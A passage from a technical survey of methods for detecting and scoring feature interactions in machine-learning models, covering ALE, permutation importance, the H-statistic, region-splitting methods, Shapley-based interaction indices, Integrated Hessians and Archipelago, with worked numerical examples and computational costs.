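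Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), makes only small changes to each row. It divides the range of x₁ into intervals. For each row in an interval, it subtracts the output with x₁ at the lower edge from the output with x₁ at the upper edge, holding the row's other features fixed. It averages these differences within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. Because ALE compares each row only with itself, the separate effect of x₂ cancels out. In the example, ALE came close to the correct straight line for x₁ and the correct parabola for x₂.

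ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence. It takes two runs per row for one feature and four for a pair, however fine the intervals. With 50 values per feature, partial dependence takes 25 times as many runs for a curve and 625 times as many for a surface.

But ALE still averages over the rows in each interval. For x₁x₂ with independent features, half the rows in an interval of width w give a difference of w and half give −w. These cancel, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

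Correlation changes the ALE curve without making it easier to interpret. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ. The slope of x₁x₂ in x₁ is x₂, whose average at a given x₁ is ρx₁. Accumulating this average gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped if ρ is positive, even though x₁x₂ has no squared term. (The 2016 paper omits the division by 2.) The partial dependence curve is still zero. Apley calls the choice between the two curves "largely academic", because nobody should interpret main effects alone when strong interactions are present. He also defines an ALE surface for pairs of features, which shows the interaction.

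Molnar and colleagues suggest ALE for dependent features but warn that it can give unintuitive plots for simple models with interactions. They advise checking for dependence before choosing a method, and using more than the usual correlation coefficient, which can be near zero even when two features are strongly dependent.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. A wrong prediction adds to the error whether it is too high or too low, so opposite effects do not cancel as they can in a partial dependence curve. *Covered Information Disentanglement* (2021) accordingly defines a feature's importance as its effect on performance "on its own and through its interactions" with the other features.

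The drawback, as with Occlusion-1, is that each interaction counts in full for every feature in it. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂, both features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model predicts perfectly. Shuffling x₁ makes the prediction wrong by 2 in about half the rows, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x₂ has the same effect. The two scores sum to 4, but shuffling both columns raises the error only to 2. If the outcome and the model are x₁ + x₂ instead, each feature again scores 2, but shuffling both raises the error to 4, which equals the sum of the scores.

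For a perfect model with independent features and squared error, a feature's score is twice the variance of all the terms that contain it, which is closely related to the total Sobol index in sensitivity analysis. An interaction among five features therefore counts five times in the sum of the scores. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) warns that when features interact, the scores do not add up to the total drop in performance.

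*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) makes a seemingly opposite criticism, that methods which remove one feature at a time "do not account for feature interactions". Its example is a pair of perfectly correlated features. Removing either one and retraining the model does no harm, because the other supplies the same information, so both seem unimportant. This problem comes from dependence between the features rather than an interaction. Permutation importance does account for the interaction in x₁x₂, but counts it twice, once for each feature.

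Permutation importance also depends on whether an effect helps prediction. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features and an outcome that was pure noise. The model overfitted, and SHAP values showed that it was using the features. Permutation importance on new data was close to zero for all of them, because none improved the predictions. By the same reasoning, an interaction learned from noise can change a model's outputs without raising permutation importance.

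### The H-statistic

None of these curves or scores measures an interaction separately from the main effects. Friedman and Popescu proposed a measure that does, the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the partial dependence surface for two features with the sum of their separate curves:

H² = Σ [PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) − PD₁(x₁) − PD₂(x₂)]² / Σ PD₁₂(x₁, x₂)².

Both sums run over the rows of the dataset, after each partial dependence function has been shifted to average zero. If the two features do not interact, the surface equals the sum of the curves and H² is 0. Software may report H instead of H², as the R package iml does, according to R Documentation's *Feature interactions*. A second version tests whether one feature interacts with any of the others by comparing the whole model with the sum of that feature's curve and the partial dependence on all the other features.

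Suppose the model is x₁x₂ and x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both curves are flat at zero and the surface is x₁x₂, so the numerator equals the denominator and H² is 1. If x₁ is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages ½, so the curve for x₂ is x₂/2. The numerator becomes the average of (x₁ − ½)², which is 1/12, and the denominator becomes the average of x₁², which is 1/3. H² falls to ¼ although the model has not changed, because part of the product now counts as a main effect of x₂.

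Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, prove that the denominator of H² generally depends on the main effects. If x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the model 3x₁ + x₁x₂ has an H² of 0.1, while 0.001x₁x₂ has an H² of 1. An interaction too small to matter can therefore have a high H².

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) reports a surprising result from boosted decision trees trained on simulated data with a real interaction between x₁ and x₂. The H-statistic was highest for the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), although none of those four features affects the outcome. When two features have almost no effect, the statistic's numerator and denominator are both close to zero, and noise in the fitted model can determine their ratio, which may explain the result.

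The calculation is also slow. Each point on the surface is an average over n rows, and the formula needs the surface at n points, so one feature pair takes about n² model runs. A dataset with 1,000 rows and 20 features has 190 feature pairs and would need 190 million runs for the surfaces alone. Analysts often use a sample of rows instead, but *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) warns that sampling makes the statistic unstable.

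Correlated features cause further errors, because H² relies on the same unrealistic combinations of feature values as partial dependence. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that the resulting errors in the partial dependence curves inflate H. Even when the function is known exactly, correlation can push H² above its supposed maximum of 1. For (x₁ − x₂)² with standard normal features, H² is 0.5 if the features are independent and 2.5 if their correlation is 0.5.

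Analysts also lack a rule for deciding which values are large. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that there are no agreed thresholds and no significance test that works for every kind of model. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) recommends checking high values against the partial dependence surface. The surface is also useful because a single number, as *VINE* (2019) observes, gives neither the shape of an interaction nor the range of values where it is strong.

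### Splitting the data into regions

REPID avoids much of the cancellation by dividing the dataset into regions and drawing a separate partial dependence curve in each. It looks for regions where the ICE curves for a chosen feature have similar shapes:

1. Calculate the ICE curve of the chosen feature for every row, and shift each curve so that its mean is zero. This removes differences in height, which do not come from interactions with the chosen feature.
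2. Measure the spread of the curves by adding up their squared distances from the average curve.
3. Try every possible split of the rows on every other feature, such as "x₂ at most 0" against "x₂ above 0". Keep the split that leaves the smallest total spread within the two groups.
4. Repeat the search within each group. Stop when the groups become too small, the tree reaches a set depth or a further split brings too little improvement.
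5. Draw the average curve for each final region, and credit each splitting feature with the share of the original spread that its splits removed.

For x₁x₂, a split on x₂ separates the rising lines from the falling lines. The spread within each group drops to zero, and x₂ is credited with the whole reduction.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 simulated cases, in which the slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. REPID split first on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the spread, and then on x₁ within both groups, which removed another 14%. The simulation formula would give shares of 80% and 20%, so REPID found the right features in the right order, and the small differences in the shares could come from the forest.

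They also examined a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The overall curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the passengers into regions, mainly by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30. For women in the upper and middle classes, or with expensive tickets, it was high at every age. The split removed 64% of the spread, so substantial differences remained within the regions.

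REPID finds regions for one feature at a time, and the regions for age may differ from those for fare. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features. At each step, GADGET adds up the spread for all the chosen features and picks the split that reduces the total most. It can use ALE differences or Shapley values in place of ICE curves.

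That choice matters when features are correlated. The REPID paper proves that correlation between the chosen feature and the others does not enter its splitting criterion, but the model can still give erratic predictions for combinations of feature values it never saw in training. In a test with a neural network and a correlation of 0.9, GADGET chose the correct first splitting feature in all 30 runs with ALE, 97% with Shapley values, and 70% with ICE curves.

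Another disadvantage of Shapley values is that each contains only a third of a three-way interaction, so higher-order effects produce less spread. In a simulation with interactions of up to four features, GADGET made more than one split in only 10% of runs for one model when it kept the original Shapley values. Recalculating them within each region raised this to 87% but took more computation.

Splitting on every feature can also produce regions that reflect noise or correlation. To select features beforehand, Herbinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcome and refit the model, then keep only the features whose spread is larger in the real model than in 95% of the refitted ones. They tested this on the outcome x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, where x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂ and a fourth feature had no effect. With few exceptions, the procedure kept x₁ and x₂ and dropped the other two, whereas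 the H-statistic was above zero for all four features.

### Describing the form of an interaction

Regions work well when an effect changes abruptly, for example between weekdays and weekends. In a gradual interaction such as sin(πx₁x₃), the curve for x₁ changes continuously with x₃, so a small number of regions gives only a rough approximation. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling how the slope of one feature's effect changes with each of the other features.

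SAILS divides the chosen feature's range into intervals and calculates the slope for each row, as ALE does. Instead of averaging the slopes in each interval, it fits an additive model that predicts the slope from the other features, with one curve per feature. If the curve for x₂ is not flat, the effect of the chosen feature depends on x₂, so the two interact.

Comparing the curves across intervals then shows the kind of interaction. For x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is always x₂, so every interval gives the same curve and SAILS classes the interaction as linear in x₁. For x₁²x₂, the slope is 2x₁x₂, and the curves have the same shape but different sizes. For sin(πx₁x₂), the shape changes between intervals. SAILS can plot all three kinds, and a single curve is enough for the first two.

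In simulations with independent features and only pairwise interactions, the method classified every type correctly. Strong correlation and nonlinear higher-order interactions made classification much less reliable, although detection remained fairly accurate.

Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a model that predicts hourly electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. All six other features appeared to interact with solar radiation. Low radiation went with higher predicted use during the day, perhaps because people turn on lights when it is overcast. High radiation raised predicted use on hot days, which would fit demand for cooling. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The p-values, all below one in a billion, are only a rough guide because the slopes come directly from the model and lack the random errors that the significance test assumes.

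Higher-order interactions remain difficult for all these methods. In the earlier example x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is +1 or −1, the ICE curves for x₁ rise in half the rows and fall in the other half. Splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone leaves the same mixture in both groups. REPID therefore finds no useful first split and stops, even though splitting on both features would separate the curves perfectly. SAILS fits flat curves for both features because the slope of the x₁ curves, x₂x₃, is not a sum of separate effects. The poor fit of its additive models would be the only warning, and Heiß and colleagues recommend checking that fit before relying on the results.

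## Competing ways to score a group of features

An interaction index explains one prediction by scoring sets of features as well as individual features. The pure interaction effects could serve as the scores, but there are too many of them to read, so most explanations only score sets up to a maximum size, usually two. With ten features, this gives ten individual scores and 45 pair scores.

If an explanation stops at pairs but its scores must add up to the prediction, the index has to credit any larger interactions to smaller sets. It can do so in more than one way. For example, when the model is the product f = x₁x₂x₃x₄, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero pure effect is therefore m = 1 for the full set. An explanation of order two has four single scores and six pair scores, but no score for the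 full set.

### The Shapley interaction index

Two features may interact strongly in the presence of some features and not at all in the presence of others. If the features in a set T are already present, the interaction of i and j is

Δ({i, j}, T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is the amount by which the presence of j changes the effect of i. For a larger set S, the general form is

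Δ(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S.

When T is empty, Δ(S, T) is the pure effect m(S). In the four-feature product, Δ({1, 2}, T) is 1 if T contains both x₃ and x₄, and 0 otherwise.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999, averages Δ over all possible sets T:

SII(S) = Σ [|T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!] Δ(S, T), summed over all sets T that share no feature with S,

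where d is the number of features. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe an equivalent procedure. Tie the features of S together as one player, put that player and the remaining features in a random order, and measure Δ with T as the features that come before the tied player. In the product, the tied pair {1, 2} shares the order with x₃ and x₄. It comes last in a third of the orders, and only then is Δ equal to 1, so the pair scores ⅓.

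The index satisfies versions of three of the Shapley axioms: additivity (usually called linearity for interaction indices), symmetry and dummy, which now gives zero to any set of two or more features that contains a dummy feature. Adding the recursive axiom makes the index unique. For a pair of features i and j, this axiom requires the score to equal the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus its Shapley value in a game without j. In the product, these values are ⅓ and 0, so the pair's score is ⅓.

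The index does not satisfy efficiency, because its single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole change in output. In the product, the four singles sum to 1, the six pairs to 2, and the four triples to 2, and the full set scores 1. The total is 6, although the output changes by only 1. A pair's score is the average amount by which one feature strengthens or weakens the effect of the other, not a share of the prediction.

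Because the score is an average, opposite effects can cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. When the third feature is absent, the output is 1 only if both of the others are present, so Δ for that pair is 1. When the third is present, either of the others is enough, so Δ is −1. Every pair therefore scores 0, while the set of all three scores −2. As the number of features in the vote increases, the sum of the scores over all sets grows without limit and alternates in sign, although the output never exceeds 1.

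### n-Shapley values

One repair keeps the pair scores and subtracts them from the single scores. For an explanation of order two,

score of i = φᵢ − ½ Σ SII({i, j}), summed over all other features j,

and each pair keeps its Shapley interaction index. The factor of ½ charges half of each pair's score to each of its two features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend the idea to any maximum order n and call the results n-Shapley values. Software often uses the name k-SII. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d they are the pure effects of all sets.

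These scores satisfy efficiency, but the single-feature scores become harder to interpret. In the four-feature product, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼ and belongs to three pairs, so its score is ¼ − ½(⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = −¼. The total is 4 × (−¼) + 6 × ⅓ = 1, as efficiency requires. The single-feature scores are negative even though no feature ever lowers this model's output. This is because the pair scores add up to 2, twice the change in output, and the single-feature scores must offset the excess.

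Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, in which each feature adds 1 by itself. Each pair receives c/2, and each single feature receives 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the scores would not add up to the output, 3 + c.) If c is greater than 6, all three single-feature scores are negative.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an index that never credits a larger interaction to a set below the maximum order. For an explanation of order k,

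- if S has fewer than k features, its score is its pure effect m(S);
- if S has exactly k features, its score is (k/d) Σ Δ(S, T) / C(d − 1, |T|), summed over all sets T that share no feature with S.

Sets of the maximum size, k, receive the effects of all larger interactions. If a set has t features and t is greater than k, its pure effect is split equally among its C(t, k) subsets of size k, where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from t.

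The Shapley value credits each pure effect to whichever of its features comes last in a random ordering, while Shapley-Taylor of order two credits it to the last two. In the four-feature product, each of the six pairs is equally likely to come last, so each pair scores ⅙, the single features score 0, and the total is 1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair ⅓ because it treats the pair as a single unit, which is as likely to come last as either of the other two features. It does this separately for each pair, so the six scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

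Shapley-Taylor keeps linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency but replaces the recursive axiom with the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a model consists of one pure interaction among the features in T, any smaller set within T scores zero unless it has the maximum order. Shapley-Taylor is the only index that satisfies all five axioms. Its name comes from the Taylor series, because the lower-order scores correspond to derivatives at the baseline and the top-order scores correspond to the remainder, which contains everything else.

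The index has been applied to a neural network that rates film reviews. In a sentence assuring fans of detective stories that they "won't be disappointed", the interaction due to the negation made up 78% of the total change in output. The index also revealed an interaction between "crisp" and the word "A" at the start of a review. The network gave "crisp" more weight in that position, which the rules of grammar would not lead a reader to expect.

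### Faith-Shap

The Shapley value has another definition, as the solution to a regression problem. Among all sets of single scores that add up exactly for the full set, it gives the best approximation to v(S) across the other sets, under a particular weighting. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend this definition to interactions. They choose scores E(T), for sets of up to k features, that minimise

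Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the outer sum covers all sets S and the inner sum covers the subsets T of S with at most k features. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) |S| (d − |S|)], so very small and very large sets count most. For the empty set and the full set the approximation must be exact, which guarantees efficiency.

The solution adds to each set's pure effect a correction for all interactions above the maximum order:

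E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × C(k, |S|) × Σ [C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|)] m(T),

summed over all sets T that contain S and have more than k features. In the four-feature product with k = 2, a pair scores ½ × 1 × 3/5 = 3/10 and a single feature scores −⅓ × 2 × 3/10 = −1/5. The total is 6 × 3/10 − 4 × 1/5 = 1.

Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both satisfy the four axioms of the Shapley value, though Tsai and colleagues present this as Faith-Shap's main advantage. The four axioms allow only one rule for single features but many for interactions. Faith-Shap is the only one of these that also solves a regression of this kind, so the regression singles it out, as the interaction distribution axiom does for Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues call their rivals' extra axioms "less natural", which is a matter of taste.

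Their examples give a better reason to prefer the regression. Suppose eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses p through friction. If p is 0.2, the full team earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person 0 because nobody earns anything alone, and gives every pair 0 because the total is also 0. Its scores don't show that teams of intermediate size earn money. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula. If p is 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a positive score of 0.1, although friction within every pair reduces the team's earnings.

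### One model, three explanations

The scores for x₁x₂x₃x₄ are easier to compare by the outputs they predict. The predicted output for a set of features is the sum of the scores of all the single features and pairs in it.

| Scores | Single | Pair | Total | Implied output with 1 feature | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
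| Shapley values only | ¼ | – | 1 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅙ | 1 | 0 | ⅙ | ½ | 1 |
| n-Shapley | −¼ | ⅓ | 1 | −¼ | −⅙ | ¼ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 |

As features are added, the model's output stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. Scores for single features and pairs can't reproduce this because they can produce only a quadratic curve in the number of features. The Faith-Shap and n-Shapley curves dip below zero at first, which lets them stay lower than Shapley-Taylor at three features. Shapley-Taylor is exact for one feature but reaches ½ at three, where the correct output is 0. With Faith-Shap's weights, the squared error is 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for n-Shapley values, 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.813 for Shapley values alone.

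In all three cases, giving each feature its own score plus half the score of each of its pairs returns the Shapley value of ¼. The methods also agree if a model has no interactions above order two. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each gives 2 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and 4 for the pair. They differ only in how they handle interactions above the highest order they report. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that Faith-Shap scores of order k can be used to answer every question about a class of models only if no model in the class has an interaction of more than k features, so some loss is unavoidable when larger interactions exist.

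A pair's score can even change sign when the maximum order rises. With k = 3, Faith-Shap gives the product's triples ½ each, its pairs −1/5 and its singles 1/20, which again sum to 1. The same pairs score 3/10 with k = 2. Shapley-Taylor is steadier because the score of a set below the maximum order is always its pure effect. When k rises from 2 to 3, the product's pairs drop from ⅙ to 0 and its triples receive ¼ each.

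The scores for a majority vote among three features depend heavily on the choice of index. Shapley-Taylor gives every pair ⅓ and every feature 0, so Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority functions are "all about interaction". The formula of Tsai and colleagues for Faith-Shap gives every feature ⅓ and every pair 0, as if the model had no pairwise interactions. Both sets of scores sum to 1 and satisfy the four axioms.

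In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) compared how well the indices reproduce v(S) in several real applications. Scores that included pairs did much better than Shapley values alone. Faith-Shap improved with every further order, which was guaranteed because the comparison used the error that Faith-Shap minimises. The other two indices did not always improve. Muschalik and colleagues still suggest n-Shapley values as a good default, because their top-order scores agree with the Shapley interaction index. Shapley-Taylor is a better choice for finding out what each feature does alone, and Faith-Shap for predicting the output for partial inputs.

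### Integrated Hessians

For models with derivatives, Integrated Gradients can produce interaction scores if an analyst applies it twice. The score it gives to feature i is itself a function of the input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore apply Integrated Gradients to that score, to find how much of feature i's importance comes from feature j. For two different features the result is

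Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

where x′ is the baseline, α and β both run from 0 to 1, and the derivative is the one at the point x′ + αβ(x − x′). The method takes its name from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. When i and j are the same feature, the formula has an extra term with a first derivative.

The scores satisfy linearity and symmetry between i and j. They also satisfy a form of efficiency, since the whole table of Γᵢⱼ sums to f(x) − f(x′). Each row sums to that feature's Integrated Gradients score. For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), both features have an Integrated Gradients score of zero because each has ½ on its own and −½ from the other.

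Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as feature i's main effect, but it can include interactions. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the score x₁x₂/2, and applying the method again splits this equally between the two features, so all four entries of the table are ¼. The pair receives Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ = ½, and each feature receives ¼ although neither has any effect alone. The three indices from game theory would all give the pair 1 and each feature 0. In the four-feature product, each of the 16 entries is 1/16, so a pair receives ⅛ and a single feature 1/16.

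The formula doesn't work on many neural networks unless it is modified. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The output is constant when z is negative and rises in a straight line when z is positive, so the second derivative is zero on both sides. All the curvature is at the bend at z = 0, where the second derivative does not exist. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at bends, and a calculation that samples second derivatives will almost always miss the bends and get zero.

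Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation given by (1/s) log(1 + e^(sz)). (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the function fall as z rises.) This spreads the bend over a short interval, where the second derivative forms a narrow peak. The area under the peak is 1, which equals the change in the ReLU's slope, so the integral now includes that change. The network needs no retraining, and earlier work had proved that the outputs and Integrated Gradients scores change very little. A larger s keeps the network closer to the original but makes the integral harder to compute. In a network with one layer, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of s.

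Smoothing does not help if the straight line from the baseline to the input never crosses a crease. One example is the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂ + ½) with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). On the line between them x₁ equals x₂, so the unit stays at ½ and the interaction score approaches zero as s grows. But the pure effect is −½, because the unit outputs ½ with both features present, 1½ with only x₁, 0 with only x₂ and ½ with neither.

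On real text, interaction scores can show how two models differ. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, and to a smaller convolutional network. DistilBERT rated it positive with 98% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The smaller network rated it negative with 98% confidence. It had negative interactions between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad", and had apparently not learned the negation.

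### Archipelago

The indices so far measure what features add beyond their separate effects. A reader may instead want the total effect of a phrase or image region. Suppose the word "bad" lowers a review's score by 0.6, "awful" lowers it by 0.7, and the two together lower it by 0.9. The pure effect of the pair is −0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = +0.4, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. A display that colours "bad, awful" as positive may confuse anyone who expects the colours to show sentiment.

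Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, make this objection to Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians. Their own method, Archipelago, scores a group I by

φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅),

where v uses a fixed baseline. This is the change in output when the whole group joins an otherwise empty input, and for the two insults it is −0.9. It equals the sum of the pure effects of all nonempty subsets of I, including the main effects. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1) the pair scores 9, not 4. If the model were 4x₁ + 5x₂, with no interaction at all, the score would still be 9. Archipelago's score is therefore the total effect of a group and gives no evidence that the features in it interact.

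Evidence of interaction comes from a separate step, which tests each pair in two contexts, with all other features present and with all of them absent:

strength of (i, j) = ½ [Δ({i, j}, all others)² + Δ({i, j}, ∅)²] / (hᵢhⱼ)²,

where hᵢ is the distance between feature i's actual value and its baseline. Squaring stops opposite signs from cancelling, so the majority vote's pairs, which score zero under the Shapley interaction index, are clearly visible. A pair that interacts only when some of the other features are present and others absent will escape the test. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare, and the method did well in tests with planted interactions.

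Archipelago then merges all overlapping pairs. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" interacts with "bad", the three words form one group. Features without interactions remain single. Merging is needed for the scores to sum to the prediction. For example, x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ equals 3 when all features are 1. With a baseline of 0, the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} each score 2. These scores add up to 4 because both include the main effect of x₂. The merged group {1, 2, 3} scores 3.

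The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) if the groups are disjoint, cover all the features and have no interactions between them. The model is then a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and each score is the change in one of these functions. Under the same conditions, removing each group from the full input would give the same scores. Tsang and colleagues add an axiom, Set Attribution, which requires a group's score to equal the value of its separate function.

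In practice, the conditions may not hold. In their illustrations, Tsang and colleagues merged only the three strongest pairs in a sentence and the five strongest in an image. All six pairs in the four-feature product are equally strong, so a limit of three could select {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The method would then return the group {1, 2, 3} and the single feature x₄, both with a score of 0, although the output has risen by 1. Merging all six pairs gives one group with a score of 1, which is correct but adds no information beyond the prediction.

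Tsang and colleagues also compared the methods' scores with people's ratings of short phrases from film reviews. When they counted only each method's most extreme scores, Archipelago had a correlation of 0.84 with the ratings, against 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and about zero for the Shapley interaction index. But the ratings reflect a phrase's total sentiment, which the last three methods do not measure. Integrated Gradients, which has no interaction scores, reached 0.74 when the team added up the scores of the words in each phrase. The test therefore supports Archipelago as a measure of total effect, but it is not evidence against the other three interaction methods as measures of interaction.

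### Contextual decomposition

All these methods treat the model as a function and can be applied to many architectures, but contextual decomposition works inside the network. It separates the contribution of a chosen group of words or pixels from that of everything else and carries the two parts through the layers to the output. Researchers first used it on LSTMs, a type of network that reads text in sequence, and later extended it to feed-forward and convolutional networks. One version combines groups step by step into a hierarchy and scores each phrase as it grows.

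Contextual decomposition needs a different rule for each kind of layer to keep the two parts separate. Janizek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no straightforward way to extend it to self-attention layers. Modern language models depend on these layers, in which each word draws on the others. The rules also involve arbitrary choices. In an example by Tsang and colleagues, the network adds a constant of 1 that belongs to neither part, and contextual decomposition divides it between them in proportion to their sizes. They report that the scores do not satisfy efficiency.

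### What exact scores cost

Calculating the Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap exactly for an arbitrary model requires the model's output for every set of features. Sixteen features require 65,536 model runs, twenty require about a million, and thirty about a billion. The maximum interaction order makes little difference, because even a single Shapley value depends on all the sets. Each index is a weighted sum of the same outputs, so an analyst who stores them can compare several indices without running the model again.

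Archipelago tests each pair of features in only two contexts, so the number of runs is proportional to d², where d is the number of features, instead of growing exponentially. Integrated Hessians needs derivatives along a single line. Janizek and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 inputs to a small network. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few features, but the gap narrowed as the number of features grew. For 500 features, they estimated that even a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index, from 200 random samples, would take 1,000 hours.

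A common shortcut is to select a few important features before calculating interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to pick out the most influential words, then calculated interactions only among those. This can discard features whose interactions matter. For example, the two features in x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ would be excluded because their individual scores are zero.

The Python package shapiq, by Muschalik and colleagues, implements most of these calculations. It computes 18 indices and related quantities exactly for small numbers of features and includes seven methods for estimating interactions from a limited number of model runs. The team compared the methods on 100 combinations of task, dataset and model, and no method was best on all of them. For explanations of single predictions, regression on sampled sets worked best. For tasks such as valuing training data, where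 v(S) depends strongly on the size of S, methods that group the sets by size were more accurate. The regression methods lost accuracy when higher-order interactions dominated.

Some models allow exact scores without evaluating every set of features. In a decision tree, each end point depends only on the features along the path to it, so a tree of depth six has no interactions among more than six features. TreeSHAP-IQ uses this structure to calculate interactions of any order, and shapiq applies it to random forests and to models from the boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) lists similar exact methods for the Shapley values of linear models, some kernel methods and Gaussian processes, and graph neural networks. The paper's own algorithm is for causal models, in which fixing one variable can make others irrelevant.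 Many sets then share the same value, and the algorithm calculates each distinct value only once.

For other models, an analyst can fit a simpler surrogate model that has a convenient structure and calculate the scores from that. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a function with one coefficient for each set of features. For d features, a tensor network stores the 2ᵈ coefficients compactly as many small arrays that multiply together. The calculation makes the features outside the set being scored partly present, all to the same degree t. The output is a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of each power adds up the contributions of all sets of one size. These totals are enough to calculate the Shapley interaction index because its weights depend only on set size. Running the surrogate at a few values of t determines the totals.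 Scoring a pair takes 4(d − 1) runs, or 36 for ten features.

The scores are exact for the surrogate but approximate for the original model. If the surrogate is within ε of the model for every set, a Shapley value can be wrong by up to 2ε and a pair's score by up to 4ε, and the bound doubles with each further order. On a diabetes dataset, Heidari and colleagues compared the results with exact scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are in the same proportions and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. A sampling method with 1,000 model runs did about equally well (0.98, 0.63 and 0.18) but took roughly 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per prediction, compared with about 0.07 seconds for the tensor network, including a share of its training time.

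The real datasets had so few features that exact scores took only about a thousand model runs or fewer. Speed matters more for larger inputs, where there are no exact scores to check against. On artificial functions of 50 and 100 features, the surrogates matched the outputs well and identified 64% to 98% of the important features, but this tested single features, not interactions.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) adapts the method to molecules by building the tensor network with one array for each atom and one link for each chemical bond. On small molecules, as few as 50 model runs gave Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. The design assumes that distant atoms affect each other mainly through the atoms between them, so a model with many direct long-range interactions would need larger arrays. Text has no equivalent of chemical bonds to show which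 words are likely to interact, and some methods for language models instead search for the few sets of words with large effects.

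## Models built from main effects and small interactions

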